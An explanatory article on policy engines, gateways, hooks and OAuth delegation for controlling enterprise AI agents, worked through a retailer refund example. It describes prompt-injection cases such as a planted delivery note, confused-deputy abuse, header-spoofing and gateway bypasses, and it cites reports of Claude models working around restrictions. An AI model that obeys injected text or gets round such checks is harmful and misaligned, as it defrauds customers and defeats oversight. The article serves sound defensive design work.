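# Central policy engines for controlling what AI agents may do in enterprises

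## What is a policy engine, and why put one in front of an AI agent?

A policy engine is software that stores an organisation's rules and decides whether a requested action complies with them. Companies have long used policy engines to decide, for example, whether a nurse may open a particular patient's file, and they now also put them in front of AI agents. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing a tool, calling it and using the result to choose the next one. Some tools only read data, but others move money, send messages or run code, and companies usually want to check those actions before they happen. The policy engine checks each proposed action against the rules, and the action then goes ahead, is blocked or waits for a person to decide.

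### One refund, from message to payment

An online retailer might give its customer-service agent three tools, one to look up orders, one to issue refunds and one to send email. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

The customer's message goes first to the harness, the ordinary program around the model that runs the loop and carries out the calls the model proposes. The harness combines the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the message and a list of the available tools into one text and sends it to the model. The list often comes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call tools. The model returns a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. In this case, it requests the order lookup with the number 4417. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the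 text, which now shows that the order was for one kettle that costs $38 and was delivered on Tuesday. On the next pass, the model requests a refund of $38 on order 4417. The harness passes this request to the payment system, which issues the refund, and a last tool call emails the customer a confirmation.

In all of this the model has only produced text. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon's cloud business, argues that controls belong in the program that invokes tools for the model, because the model can affect the outside world only through that program. Suppose the retailer's only rule is that the agent may refund up to $100 on an order that belongs to the customer in the conversation, and that anything larger goes to a member of staff. The $38 refund goes through. If the model tries to refund $380 because it misread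 a price or a persistent customer persuaded it, the request doesn't reach the payment system until a member of staff has reviewed it.

An attacker can also cause a wrong refund through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. A fraudster could place an order and write in the delivery-notes field that support systems must refund this order twice and email the account history to an outside address. When the agent looks up the order, the model receives the note in the same text as the retailer's own instructions and may act on it.

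### The question the engine answers

Authorisation means deciding whether someone may do a particular thing, once their identity is known. Policy engines usually break this decision into four parts. The principal is the user, the agent or the combination of the two on whose authority the request is made. The action is what they want to do, such as issue a refund, and the resource is what the action applies to, such as order 4417. The context is any other facts the rule needs, such as the amount or the date of the order.

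The model supplies the amount in its tool call, so the amount may be wrong or chosen by an attacker, and the rule has to constrain it. The customer's identity should never come from the model. In the AWS design, a token from the login system carries facts about the customer, and the model cannot alter it.

An enforcement point intercepts the action and sends a request to a decision point, which evaluates it against the rules and returns a verdict for the enforcement point to apply. This split became standard through XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, which the standards body OASIS first ratified in 2003. XACML took the two terms from an earlier internet document, RFC 2904. In XACML, the enforcement point translates the request into a standard form before forwarding it. The decision point then finds the policies that apply, fetches any missing facts from other systems and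 returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable if no policy covers the request, or Indeterminate if the evaluation failed.

With this arrangement the retailer can have enforcement points in its website, its call-centre software and its agent's harness, and still change the refund limit in one place. The weakness is that a decision point can't enforce anything by itself, so the rule has no effect on a program that never queries the decision point.

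The rules come in two main styles. One is role-based access control, in which administrators attach permissions to roles and assign people or programs to those roles. At the retailer, a "support" role might cover order lookups and refunds, while a "warehouse" role would cover neither. Anyone can see what an employee may do by reading a short list. Roles are rather coarse for an agent, because a role that includes the refund tool allows refunds of any size on any order.

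Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow a request based on the properties of the principal, the action, the resource and the context. XACML is mainly a language for writing such rules. The retailer's $100 rule is an example, since it compares the amount with a limit and the owner of the order with the customer in the conversation. Attribute-based rules can still use roles, because a role can be treated as another attribute, but the approach is less simple. An administrator has to evaluate the rules against live data to find out what somebody may do, and a wrong attribute leads to a wrong decision.

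Two general-purpose engines come up often in work on agents. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source decision point with its own rule language, Rego. Cedar is an open-source rule language and engine that AWS developed and deliberately kept limited so that other software can analyse the rules for mistakes. Neither engine contains a language model. Both are deterministic, meaning that each always returns the same answer when given the same rules, request and attached facts.

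### The reference monitor

The principle behind policy engines is three decades older than XACML. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might be hostile and able to run their own programs. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, a file or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it for every such attempt, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

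Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this confinement did not apply when the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so the check did not always run. The operating system itself could not serve as the check either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify.

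The fit with agents is close. Anderson worried about a user with legitimate access who might do anything with it, and an agent that reads strangers' text is in much that position. The requirements carry over almost word for word:

- If the retailer's agent can also run code on a machine that holds the payment system's password, it can issue refunds without the check ever running.
- *Agenra* (2026), which presents a rule language for agents, makes tamper-proofing concrete: the agent may request calls, but it may not change the policy or issue approvals, and the code that dispatches the calls needs the same protection as the monitor.
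- A few pages of rules are something a person can read through, and a model with billions of parameters is not.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the resulting cycle. The monitor suspends a proposed call, works out the state it would lead to, and either lets it run or discards it and returns a structured explanation so that the agent can try something else. Putting a deterministic policy outside the model is now the dominant defence, according to *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents for industrial maintenance.

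A check outside the model can still be wrong, and it can enforce only the rules that someone has written. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built four monitors of increasing strength and tested each against 33 working attack variants, such as adding an extra recipient to an email. A list of permitted tools let 27 through. Naive checks on each tool call's arguments let 18 through, careful checks let 6 through, and a monitor that tied permissions to the current task let 1 through.

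### Why instructions do not bind the model

The easy alternative is to put a rule such as "never refund more than $100" in the system prompt. When Microsoft introduced a specification for controlling agents, it called system prompts useful but not enforceable, because the instruction sits in the same stream as the user's input, retrieved documents, tool results and possibly an attacker's text.

Vendors try to stop prompt injection by detecting it, by training models to give instructions priority over data, or by marking for the model which parts are data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that all of these impose a distinction between instructions and data on a system that does not inherently make one. In SQL injection, an older attack, a database runs a stranger's input as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this because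 a database can keep commands and data apart. The NCSC thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a comparable cure, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the security organisation OWASP called it an "unresolved problem", as quoted in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

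The NCSC prefers to think of the model as a confusable deputy. The retailer's agent can issue refunds and the fraudster can't, so the fraudster tries to get the agent to issue one for them. On that view, it makes sense to limit what the agent can do when it is confused.

Experiments mostly support this, with a wrinkle. Aljumaily and colleagues ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through 156 attacks per defence:

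| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, smaller model | Attacks that succeeded, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Untrusted text marked, plus a language model as detector | 12% | 0% |
| Task-bound monitor outside the model | 1.3% | 7.7% |

On the larger model, the detector did better than the monitor. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and such defences tend to look good until somebody designs an attack for them. Aljumaily and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had reported near-zero attack success rates. The monitor's result depends much less on whether the model resists the attack. With the monitor in place, the larger model proposed the attacker's call in 84% of the attacks, and the monitor stopped nearly all of those calls. Stronger models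 may well resist more attacks than these two did, but it is hard to tell from this experiment how many more.

An agent can also break a written rule without being attacked. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested agents on simulated airline customer service, where the airline's policy was a document in the model's instructions and the tools carried out any well-formed request. In 78% of the failures with GPT-4o-mini, an older budget model, the final database was wrong, for example because of a forbidden cancellation, but no tool had reported an error. Adding four small deterministic checks that ran before any change to the database raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from one check, on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. Another check was right only 5% of the time when it blocked something, so a badly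 written rule can get in the way of legitimate work. Better models seem to reduce the problem without eliminating it. With the newer GPT-5.2, the checks raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, though in a single small experiment that was not repeated.

### Fixed workflows, human approval and checks inside the tools

A retailer that doesn't trust its agent to make decisions could have a programmer fix the steps in advance (look up the order, compare the amount with the limit, pay, send the email), so that the model only reads the customer's message and words the reply. AWS argues that this suits well-understood processes but defeats the purpose of using a language model, since the result is a traditional application with a chat window. The fixed steps don't cover cases the programmer did not foresee, such as a customer with two partly damaged parcels, one of them a gift for someone else. And if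 a model's output feeds into any of the steps, some of the original risk returns.

Or a person could approve every action. That gives up most of the labour the agent was meant to save, and people who see hundreds of harmless requests a day stop reading them, which AWS calls approval fatigue. Repeated attempts can get past even a reviewer who never tires. If the reviewer misses one bad request in ten, the probability that at least one of 22 gets through is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer of roughly this quality, with no monitor in front, facing a model that was under an attacker's full control and kept asking. Severe actions got through in 92.6% of episodes without fatigue, and in all of them once the reviewer tired. The reviewer's error rates were assumptions, so the exact figures mean little, but repeated attempts make a miss more likely at any realistic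 error rate. Human approval makes more sense for the few cases that a rule picks out, like the retailer's refunds above $100.

Putting the checks inside the tools also works. In the retail tasks of the benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used, the tools already refuse forbidden changes, and extra checks in front of them added little. If the retailer's refund function rejects anything above $100, a policy engine adds no protection for that rule. However, AWS objects that security logic becomes hard to audit once it is scattered over many tools and services.

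### What an agent changes

The need for this control is urgent because agents behave differently from the software that access control was developed for. The code for a website's refund page fixes which requests the page can make, and a reviewer can read it beforehand. An agent chooses its actions at run time, partly based on text that nobody at the company has seen. If one approach fails, it may look for another. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, all with minimal real-world impact, in which the company's Claude models worked around restrictions or took actions on real websites that they should not have taken.

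Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. In Microsoft's example, a credential for Slack, the workplace chat service, is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. At the retailer, the agent is permitted to look up orders and send emails, but if it looks up one customer's order and then emails another customer, it may have leaked a home address. A rule that checks only the email can't catch this. OPA and Cedar can take the earlier lookup into account only if another program records it and includes it in the request. Microsoft's main complaint about using them for agents is that, although they are mature tools for evaluating a request, they don't define when in an agent's loop to evaluate one, what history to collect first, or how to enforce the decision.

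## Where can a policy stop an agent's action?

OPA and Cedar return a decision when a program sends them a request, so a company still has to choose which program sends the request and when. MCP doesn't settle this because, as Microsoft points out, it has no built-in step that evaluates a policy before a call runs.

Suppose the fraudster's delivery note gets the model to propose a call to the email tool, with the account history in the body and an outside address as the recipient. The harness reads the proposal and sends it over the network to a tool server, the program that offers the email tool through MCP. The operating system beneath the harness opens the network connection. The tool server passes the message to the retailer's mail system, which sends it. The retailer can put an enforcement point in the harness, on the network, in the mail system or in the operating system, and the facts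 available to a rule differ in each place.

### A hook in the harness

A hook is code that the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as just before it carries out a tool call. Developers usually build harnesses with a framework, and the common frameworks support hooks. LangChain has callback handlers, for example, and Google's Agent Development Kit has plugins.

For the retailer's email, the hook gets the tool's name, the recipient and the body in readable form before anything leaves the machine. It can also use anything else the harness holds, such as the customer's identity, the earlier lookups and the delivery note. And it covers tools that don't use the network, such as one that edits a local file.

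A hook can't control what a tool does once it is running. Docker gives the example of a coding agent that troubleshoots failing tests and may write temporary scripts, install packages and rerun the tests repeatedly before a person reviews the result. A hook on the "run a command" tool receives the text of each command, but if a command starts a script, the script can send an email without another tool call. Hooks also can't control an agent whose developer left them out.

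### A gateway on the network

A gateway is a network proxy that an agent's tool calls pass through to reach the tools. It works with any harness because it handles only the requests the harness sends.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes its AgentCore Gateway as the enforcement point and a companion service, Policy, as the rules engine. An administrator writes rules in Cedar or Dogwood, both open-source policy languages, and attaches them to a gateway, which then holds each request until the engine has evaluated it. The gateway can present the tools of many servers to the agent as one MCP server. According to Classmethod's *I tried out the Agent Target of AgentCore Gateway*, the gateway can also forward traffic to other agents and route calls to models.

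AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says enforcement stays reliable however the developer built the agent, but this is true only of requests that go through the gateway. An agent that has the mail system's password and a network route to it can bypass the gateway and send email directly.

A gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, documentation from the security vendor Akto, describes a setup with two gateways. The first sits in front of the agent and receives only the user's request and the agent's final response, so a second one between the agent and its tools has to check the tool calls. Akto also warns that anyone with permission to start the agent directly can bypass the first gateway unless the service hosting the agent accepts requests only from that gateway.

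Google's Agent Gateway has one mode for inbound traffic, from clients to agents, and another for outbound traffic, from agents to tools, other agents and outside services. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* says that outbound traffic needs an access rule that explicitly allows it, and that the gateway by default blocks any remote tool missing from the company's registry. These access rules don't apply to inbound traffic. The gateway carries only HTTP, the web protocol, and governs agents on two of Google's own platforms, so a company with agents from several vendors needs other controls for agents that run elsewhere.

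The policies in Google's examples permit or block tools by name, so the retailer could allow only order lookups and refunds. The $100 limit takes more work because the amount is one of the tool's arguments. For checks on content, Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* describes a second kind of policy that sends the whole request to a separate service. This service can be Google's filter for prompt injection and leaked data, an engine for rules in natural language, or one that the company runs itself. The gateway doesn't verify the certificate of a company-run service, so Google advises companies to keep it inside their private network.

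### Tool names in the headers

An HTTP request has headers, which are short labelled fields that network equipment routinely reads, and a body, which holds the content. MCP used to put the tool's name only in the body, so a gateway had to decrypt and parse each request before it could apply even a simple rule. Körbächer (2026) says in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* that in most cases companies never wrote such rules.

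Since the revision of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) has required an `Mcp-Method` header, which gives the kind of request, and for tool calls an `Mcp-Name` header, which gives the tool. For a refund, the values might be `tools/call` and `issue_refund`. A dishonest client could put `lookup_order` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body, so that the gateway approves one tool and the server runs the other. Any server that processes the body must therefore reject a request if these headers don't match the body.

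A tool's author can also mark some of its arguments to be copied into headers. Only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values qualify, so the refund tool's amount could be copied if it were in cents, but not if it were a decimal amount in dollars. An email tool's list of recipients doesn't qualify, so a gateway with a rule about recipients still has to read the request body.

A client that uses an older version of the protocol can send the new headers without any server comparing them with the body, so Körbächer advises gateways to reject such requests or route them to a path that inspects the body. Gateways also need to decode header values before checking them, because clients encode values with unusual characters, such as "São Paulo", and a rule that skips the decoding never matches. None of this applies to a tool server that runs on the agent's own machine and exchanges messages with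 the harness directly, because those messages never cross the network.

### The target system and the operating system

A check in the mail or payment system applies to every caller, including a script that bypassed both the harness and the gateway. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a republished AWS post, describes an agent that can write its own database queries about claims. The data service applies row and column limits when the query runs, so even a query for all the data returns only what the caller's role may read.

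The retailer's payment system could likewise refuse any refund larger than the order, whichever program requests it. But it receives the request without the conversation, so it can't check whether the customer asked for a refund or a planted note caused it. The mail system is even less able to spot a harmful request, because a shop normally emails outside addresses. The retailer can also use only the rules that each system's vendor supports, and has to set them up separately in each one.

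A policy check at the operating system level covers a coding agent's scripts as well as its tool calls, because a program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. The research system Tether traces these calls as they happen. *The Container Was Always There*, by suthakamal, describes a policy engine that runs outside the agent's process and checks which program is running and which destination it contacts. The engine lets an agent install a verified add-on but not run an unreviewed program.

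But the operating system has little information about what an action means. At that level, refunds of $38 and $380 both appear as encrypted connections to the same payment server. The retailer could use the operating system to stop its agent from contacting an unknown mail server, but not to apply the refund limit.

### Eight points in the agent's loop

The Agent Governance Toolkit is Microsoft's open-source software for enforcement in and around the harness. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* presents seven packages, of which one is a policy engine and the others handle matters such as agents' identities and emergency shutdown. The engine attaches to the hooks that existing frameworks already offer, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) added the Agent Control Specification, which sets out when a harness should request a verdict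 and what it should send. It names eight points in the loop, and the retailer could use them like this:

| Interception point | What the retailer could check there |
|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | That the agent has its three tools and no others |
| `input` | The customer's message, before the model receives it |
| `pre_model_call` | The full text that the harness is about to send to the model |
| `post_model_call` | The model's response, before the harness acts on it |
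| `pre_tool_call` | The tool's name and arguments, such as the refund amount |
| `post_tool_call` | The order record, with any planted note, before it reaches the model |
| `output` | The final reply to the customer |
| `agent_shutdown` | The session as a whole, for the audit log |

At each interception point, the harness passes its current data to the specification's software, which converts the data into a standard input for the policy engine. The input contains the name of the interception point and the value being checked, here the email's recipient and body. It also contains a snapshot of whatever else the harness supplies, such as the user's role and earlier tool calls. Another field describes the tool, including how sensitive the data it handles may be.

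The last part of the input is evidence. A Rego rule can compare an address with a list, but it can't determine whether free text reveals a customer's account history. So the company can configure a classifier, a language model or an outside service to examine the text first and add its result to the input. The rule might then block an email if the classifier flags personal data and the recipient isn't the customer. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* guarantees the same verdict only for the same input and the same evidence, so if a language model rates the same email differently on two occasions, the verdicts may differ too.

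The engine keeps no memory between requests. This makes it easy to run many copies, but the harness has to send the relevant history with every request.

### One email rule in two programs

Frameworks have different hooks, so a company that uses several would normally have to rewrite each rule for each one. Microsoft demonstrates a way to avoid this with an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company.

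The company writes one rule in Rego and one manifest, a configuration file that ties the rule to the point before a tool call. The manifest also specifies where to find the tool's name and arguments in the harness's data, and it gives the email tool a clearance of "internal". A harness written in Python loads the manifest. When the model proposes an email to an outside address, the harness submits the call to the engine, which runs the rule on the recipient and returns "deny". A second harness, written in JavaScript, loads the same manifest and gets the same verdict for the same call. The verdicts match because the Python and JavaScript software kits load the same compiled engine and the same Rego rule. Microsoft also tests that its .NET and Rust kits return identical verdicts.

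The retailer couldn't use this rule unchanged, because its agent is supposed to write to customers. The retailer's version would compare the recipient with the address in the customer's account. The harness would take that address from the login and put it in the snapshot.

The demonstration ends when the policy engine returns a decision. The specification leaves enforcement to the harness, so a harness with a bug that makes it ignore "deny" will send the email whichever of the two languages the policy is written in.

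### Verdicts, and the cost of asking a person

An engine can do more than allow or block. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* lists five verdicts:

- Allow lets the action proceed.
- Warn lets it proceed, and the harness records or displays a warning.
- Deny blocks it.
- Transform replaces the content with a changed version, for example an email with the card number redacted.
- Escalate refers the action to a person, and the harness must block it if no approver is available.

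Redaction suits text better than amounts. If a rule cut a $380 refund to $100, the model might still tell the customer that $380 was coming, unless the harness reported the change to the model.

Escalation takes up staff time. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 2,000 refund conversations a day, with three tool calls in each. If staff had to approve every call, they would receive 6,000 requests a day. If 3% of the refunds are above $100, the refund rule would send them only 60. *Policy Enforcement Latency*, published by PolicyLayer, a vendor of policy checks, says a human approval takes between one minute and one hour. Even at one minute each, 6,000 approvals would take 100 hours of staff time a day, while 60 would take one hour.

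Approval fatigue sets in well before staff run out of time to review requests, and some people then turn the requests off. Runtime Guard describes a coding tool whose constant prompts wore users out, while the setting that skipped them led to destructive actions. The tool later gained a classifier that approves ordinary actions and escalates only those that seem to need human review. This reduces the number of prompts, but the classifier also makes mistakes.

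### When the check itself fails

A decision service can crash, respond too slowly or return something unreadable. In these cases, an enforcement point that fails closed blocks the action, and one that fails open lets it through. The Agent Control Specification fails closed, so any error in the engine produces a "deny". Google's sample configurations give the decision service one second to respond and disable failing open. Failing closed means that an outage of the decision service also stops legitimate work. The retailer might accept that for refunds but still let harmless lookups through during an outage.

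Setup mistakes can defeat these controls. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit denies an action when an evaluation fails but allows every action when no rules are loaded. If a developer forgets the policy files, the dashboard shows "governed" even though the agent has no restrictions. For live systems, Microsoft recommends a strict mode, in which the engine denies any action that no rule permits.

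The connection between the engine and the enforcement point can also fail. Nirmata's *Policy Driven Authorization for AI Agents with Kyverno and AWS AgentCore* (2026) describes how to connect Kyverno, another policy engine, to Amazon's gateway. A small program translates Kyverno's verdict into the format that the gateway expects. When Kyverno denies a request, the program must return only a response for the agent. If it also includes a version of the original request, the gateway may ignore the denial and carry out the request. The engine's log would still contain a correct refusal, so to detect the failure the retailer would have to attempt a forbidden email and check whether it arrived.

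### How much time a check adds

The available measurements come mostly from vendors, and they measure different things:

| Check | Who measured it | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only, in the agent's own process | Microsoft | 0.009 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Rules, trust checks and audit log, in the same process | Microsoft | 0.07 ms | 0.42 ms |
| PolicyLayer's checks in live deployments | PolicyLayer | 36 ms | 96 ms |

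(The 99th percentile is the time within which 99 of 100 checks finish.)

Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) ran on one Windows computer without a network, and writing the audit log took about two thirds of the 0.07 ms. In its launch announcement, Microsoft promised less than 0.1 ms at the 99th percentile. The rules alone meet that figure, but the full set of checks does not. For messages between agents on different machines, Microsoft expects 5 to 50 ms, mainly for cryptography and the network.

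PolicyLayer's figures cover 1.2 million transactions at three customers over 90 days. Its totals add the percentiles of two separate stages, so 96 ms is probably somewhat too high. Tetrate's *Envoy AI Gateway Latency* reports a Broadcom test in which the open-source Envoy AI Gateway, without making a policy decision, added about 2 ms to traffic to language models. Tetrate sells a product built on that gateway.

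Microsoft puts a single call to a language model at 200 to 2,000 ms. PolicyLayer's median latency would add 2% to 18% to that, and Microsoft's in-process checks would add almost nothing. The difference might add up for an agent that makes hundreds of quick calls, but a customer waiting for a refund would not notice it.

### Gateway or hook?

Speed seldom decides where to put a control, so the dispute is mainly about how independent the control is of the agent and how much information it has. Supporters of gateways argue that a control inside the agent's own program is too easy to disable. According to Microsoft's documentation, as quoted in Runtime Guard, the toolkit's policy engine and the agents run in the same process. An attacker who gets code to run in that process could tamper with the engine, which breaks Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor. Chris McHenry of Aviatrix,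 a firewall company that supports the specification, calls the network "the one layer the agent doesn't control". Another argument is organisational, since a security team can put a gateway in front of forty agents without relying on each developer to install a hook correctly.

Supporters of hooks reply that a gateway has too little information and gives poor explanations when it blocks an action. A verdict under the Agent Control Specification can include a reason and a message for the harness, which a developer could pass on to the model. An agent that receives "the recipient must match the customer's account" can correct the address, while an agent that sees only a failed connection may try again or look for another route.

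A refusal on the network can also include a reason, so the point about explanations is weaker than it sounds. Under MCP, a server that refuses a request for lack of permission can name the required permission in a header, and Körbächer warns that a gateway that strips out this header breaks the exchange. The engine that suthakamal describes also runs outside the agent's process, but the agent can read its own restrictions and propose changes for a person to approve.

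The point about information is stronger. A gateway can record the calls that pass through it, but it has no access to the customer's original message or a file the agent read locally unless the harness sends them.

A company can enforce policy in both the harness and a firewall, possibly from one set of rules. Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* converts a policy file written for the harness into firewall rules that block everything not explicitly allowed, with no change to the agent's code. A firewall can match destinations and text patterns, but it probably couldn't compare a refund with the customer's order.

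For the retailer, a gateway is probably the better place to start, because all three of its tools are on other machines and the retailer can close every other network route out of the harness. A company whose agents mostly edit files and run code on developers' laptops would get much less from a gateway and need hooks and limits in the operating system first.

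## On whose authority does an agent act?

Wherever the retailer enforces its refund rule, the request to the policy engine must specify a principal. When a customer asks the agent for a refund, the principal could be the customer, the agent or both, and the choice affects which refunds the rules allow.

### Borrowed, separate and combined identities

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to borrow the user's credentials. After the customer logs in, the harness uses the customer's session for every call, and the order system treats each call as if the customer had clicked a button on the website. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for trading one credential for another, calls this impersonation. The agent can't exceed the customer's rights, but unless someone narrows the credential, it gets all of them, including ones it doesn't need, such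 as the right to close the account. The logs show only the customer, so in a dispute about a cancelled order, the retailer can't tell whether the customer or the agent cancelled it.

Alternatively, an agent can have its own identity, much as an employee has an account. This suits work that runs without a user's request, such as a nightly job that emails customers about late parcels. Model Context Protocol has an optional extension that lets a program log in this way with its own credentials, without anyone taking part. The logs then show the agent but not which customer it was serving.

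The third arrangement is delegation, in which the agent acts on behalf of a user and each request carries both identities. A rule can then check both what the user may do and what the agent may do.

### The confused deputy

Suppose the retailer gives the agent only an identity of its own. The agent serves every customer, so it needs the right to look up any order. A fraudster logs in with an ordinary account and asks where order 5120, which belongs to someone else, was delivered. The fraudster's account gives no access to that order. But the order system receives the request from the agent, which may read every order, so the system returns the address.

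This is the confused-deputy problem, in which a program has more rights than the person it serves, and that person gets it to use those rights on their behalf. The fraudster may only have to ask the agent, without planting a note.

The remedy is to allow only what the user and the agent may both do, which is the intersection of their permissions:

| Principal | Orders covered | Largest refund |
|---|---|---|
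| Customer | The customer's own | The price paid |
| Agent | Everyone's | $100 |
| Agent acting for the customer | The customer's own | The price paid or $100, whichever is lower |

The customer's row lists what a customer is entitled to receive, because customers can't issue refunds themselves. If the retailer counted only what they can do in the payment system, the intersection with the agent's permissions would contain no refunds. For staff, the retailer can use their own refund limits. If a trainee may refund up to $50 and a supervisor up to $500, an agent with a $100 limit may refund up to $50 when acting for the trainee and $100 when acting for the supervisor.

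The intersection limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. A fraudster who wants a second refund on their own order is still asking for something both rows permit. If a supervisor with access to every account asks the agent to summarise complaints, and one of them contains planted instructions, the intersection covers every account too.

### Trading one token for another

To apply the intersection, the payment system needs reliable evidence of both identities. This evidence usually comes in a token, a small signed file of statements (called claims) about who is making a request and what they may do. OAuth is the common standard by which programs obtain tokens, so that they don't need the user's password. With token exchange, an extension of OAuth, a refund could work like this:

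1. The customer logs in, and the retailer's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, issues one about the customer. It can include a `may_act` claim, which names the support agent as a party that may act for the customer.
2. When the model proposes a refund, the harness sends the server the customer's token and a second token that identifies the agent. It also names the system it wants to call and the permission it wants there.
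3. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this customer.
4. If so, the server issues a new token for the payment system.
5. The harness attaches the new token to the refund request. The payment system verifies the signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient, and then applies its rules to the claims or sends them to the policy engine.

The claims in the new token might look like this:

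```json
{
  "sub": "customer-2081",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "https://payments.retailer.example",
  "scope": "refund",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

Here `sub` is the customer, `act` is the agent acting for the customer, `aud` is the system that should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. In Jones and colleagues' examples, one exchanged token lasts a minute and another lasts an hour. If the harness sends only the customer's token, the agent impersonates the customer, because the server has no evidence of the agent's identity.

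The standard leaves the decision in step 3 almost entirely to the company. It makes the decision subject to policy but does not define the policy, as *AuthZEN Binding for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Gazitt, 2026), a draft proposal, points out. Under the proposal, the server would turn each exchange into requests in a standard format for policy engines, with a separate decision on the authority of the party asking for the token.

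### When one agent calls another

Suppose the support agent passes refunds to a payments agent, which serves the whole company and may refund up to $1,000. The payments agent's harness exchanges the support agent's token for a new one. In the new token, `sub` still names the customer, but `act` now names the payments agent, with the support agent nested inside it as an earlier actor.

The nested entry is only a record. Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to base access decisions on the main claims and the current actor, and to disregard earlier actors. The payment system would therefore apply the $1,000 limit, even though an agent limited to $100 started the request. To keep the lower limit, the authorisation server could write it into the new token's permissions, or the retailer could check the support agent's request before the payments agent accepts it, while the support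 agent is still the current actor.

A gateway can similarly obscure which agent is acting. *Identity for AI*, documentation from the login-system vendor Ping Identity, gives an example in which a gateway exchanges a user's token for a new one that names the gateway as the actor. If several agents share that gateway, the target system can't tell them apart by the current actor alone.

Revoking access is also harder after an exchange. Under the standard, each exchange is a one-time event, and revoking the original token need not revoke the new one. If the retailer shuts down the support agent during an attack, tokens the payments agent has already obtained may keep working until they expire, which is a good reason to keep their lifetimes short.

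Two drafts may close some of these gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record actors, which existing standards lack. The IETF's *oauth-ai-agent-instance* (2026) would identify the particular running copy of an agent, along with its model and platform, and set rules for agents that start sub-agents.

### Deciding once or at every call

A company can decide what an agent may do when it grants the agent access, each time the agent makes a call, or both. MCP's enterprise-managed authorisation is an example of the first approach.

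Under MCP's standard arrangement, each employee authorises each tool server separately. The draft standard *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) explains that these connections are not visible to the company's identity provider, the system through which employees log in. Under an MCP extension that builds on this draft, the identity provider decides who may connect to which server. Carleton (2026), in the announcement *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, declared the extension stable in June and named Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among its adopters.

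Suppose a member of the retailer's support staff uses an agent that connects to an order server. The employee logs in, and the client (the application that runs the agent) receives a token that proves the employee's identity. The client sends this token to the identity provider and asks for access to the order server. The identity provider checks the request against the administrator's policy, which might require the employee to belong to the support group. If the policy allows access, the identity provider signs a short-lived grant. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes the grant as a statement that this user, through this client, may reach this server. The client then sends the grant to the order server's own authorisation server, which can narrow or refuse the access. If access is granted, the client receives an access token to attach to every call.

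In Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the identity provider evaluates policy once, before the calls begin. A later revision of the draft standard, IETF's *ID JWT Authz Grant* (2026), gives an example in which the grant lasts 5 minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. Companies can choose other lifetimes, but with these, an agent that made one call a minute would make 1,440 calls under one policy decision.

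According to Model Context Protocol, revoking an employee's access at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all clients. That should be true of new grants, but an access token that the order server accepts for 24 hours could keep working after the revocation unless the server also receives notice of it.

Deciding at grant time works well for facts that stay the same all day, such as whether an employee works in support, but badly for the $100 limit, because at that point nobody has proposed a refund. *Authorization and Governance for AI Agents* (ashwinijwaghmare7, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security community blog, gives the example of a user who asks a finance agent to create a purchase order for 70,000. The user and the agent both have permission to call the purchasing system, but the amount exceeds a threshold, so the policy engine asks for approval. The engine checks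 the boundaries between organisations and the sensitivity of the data before it considers approval, so an approver can't override those restrictions.

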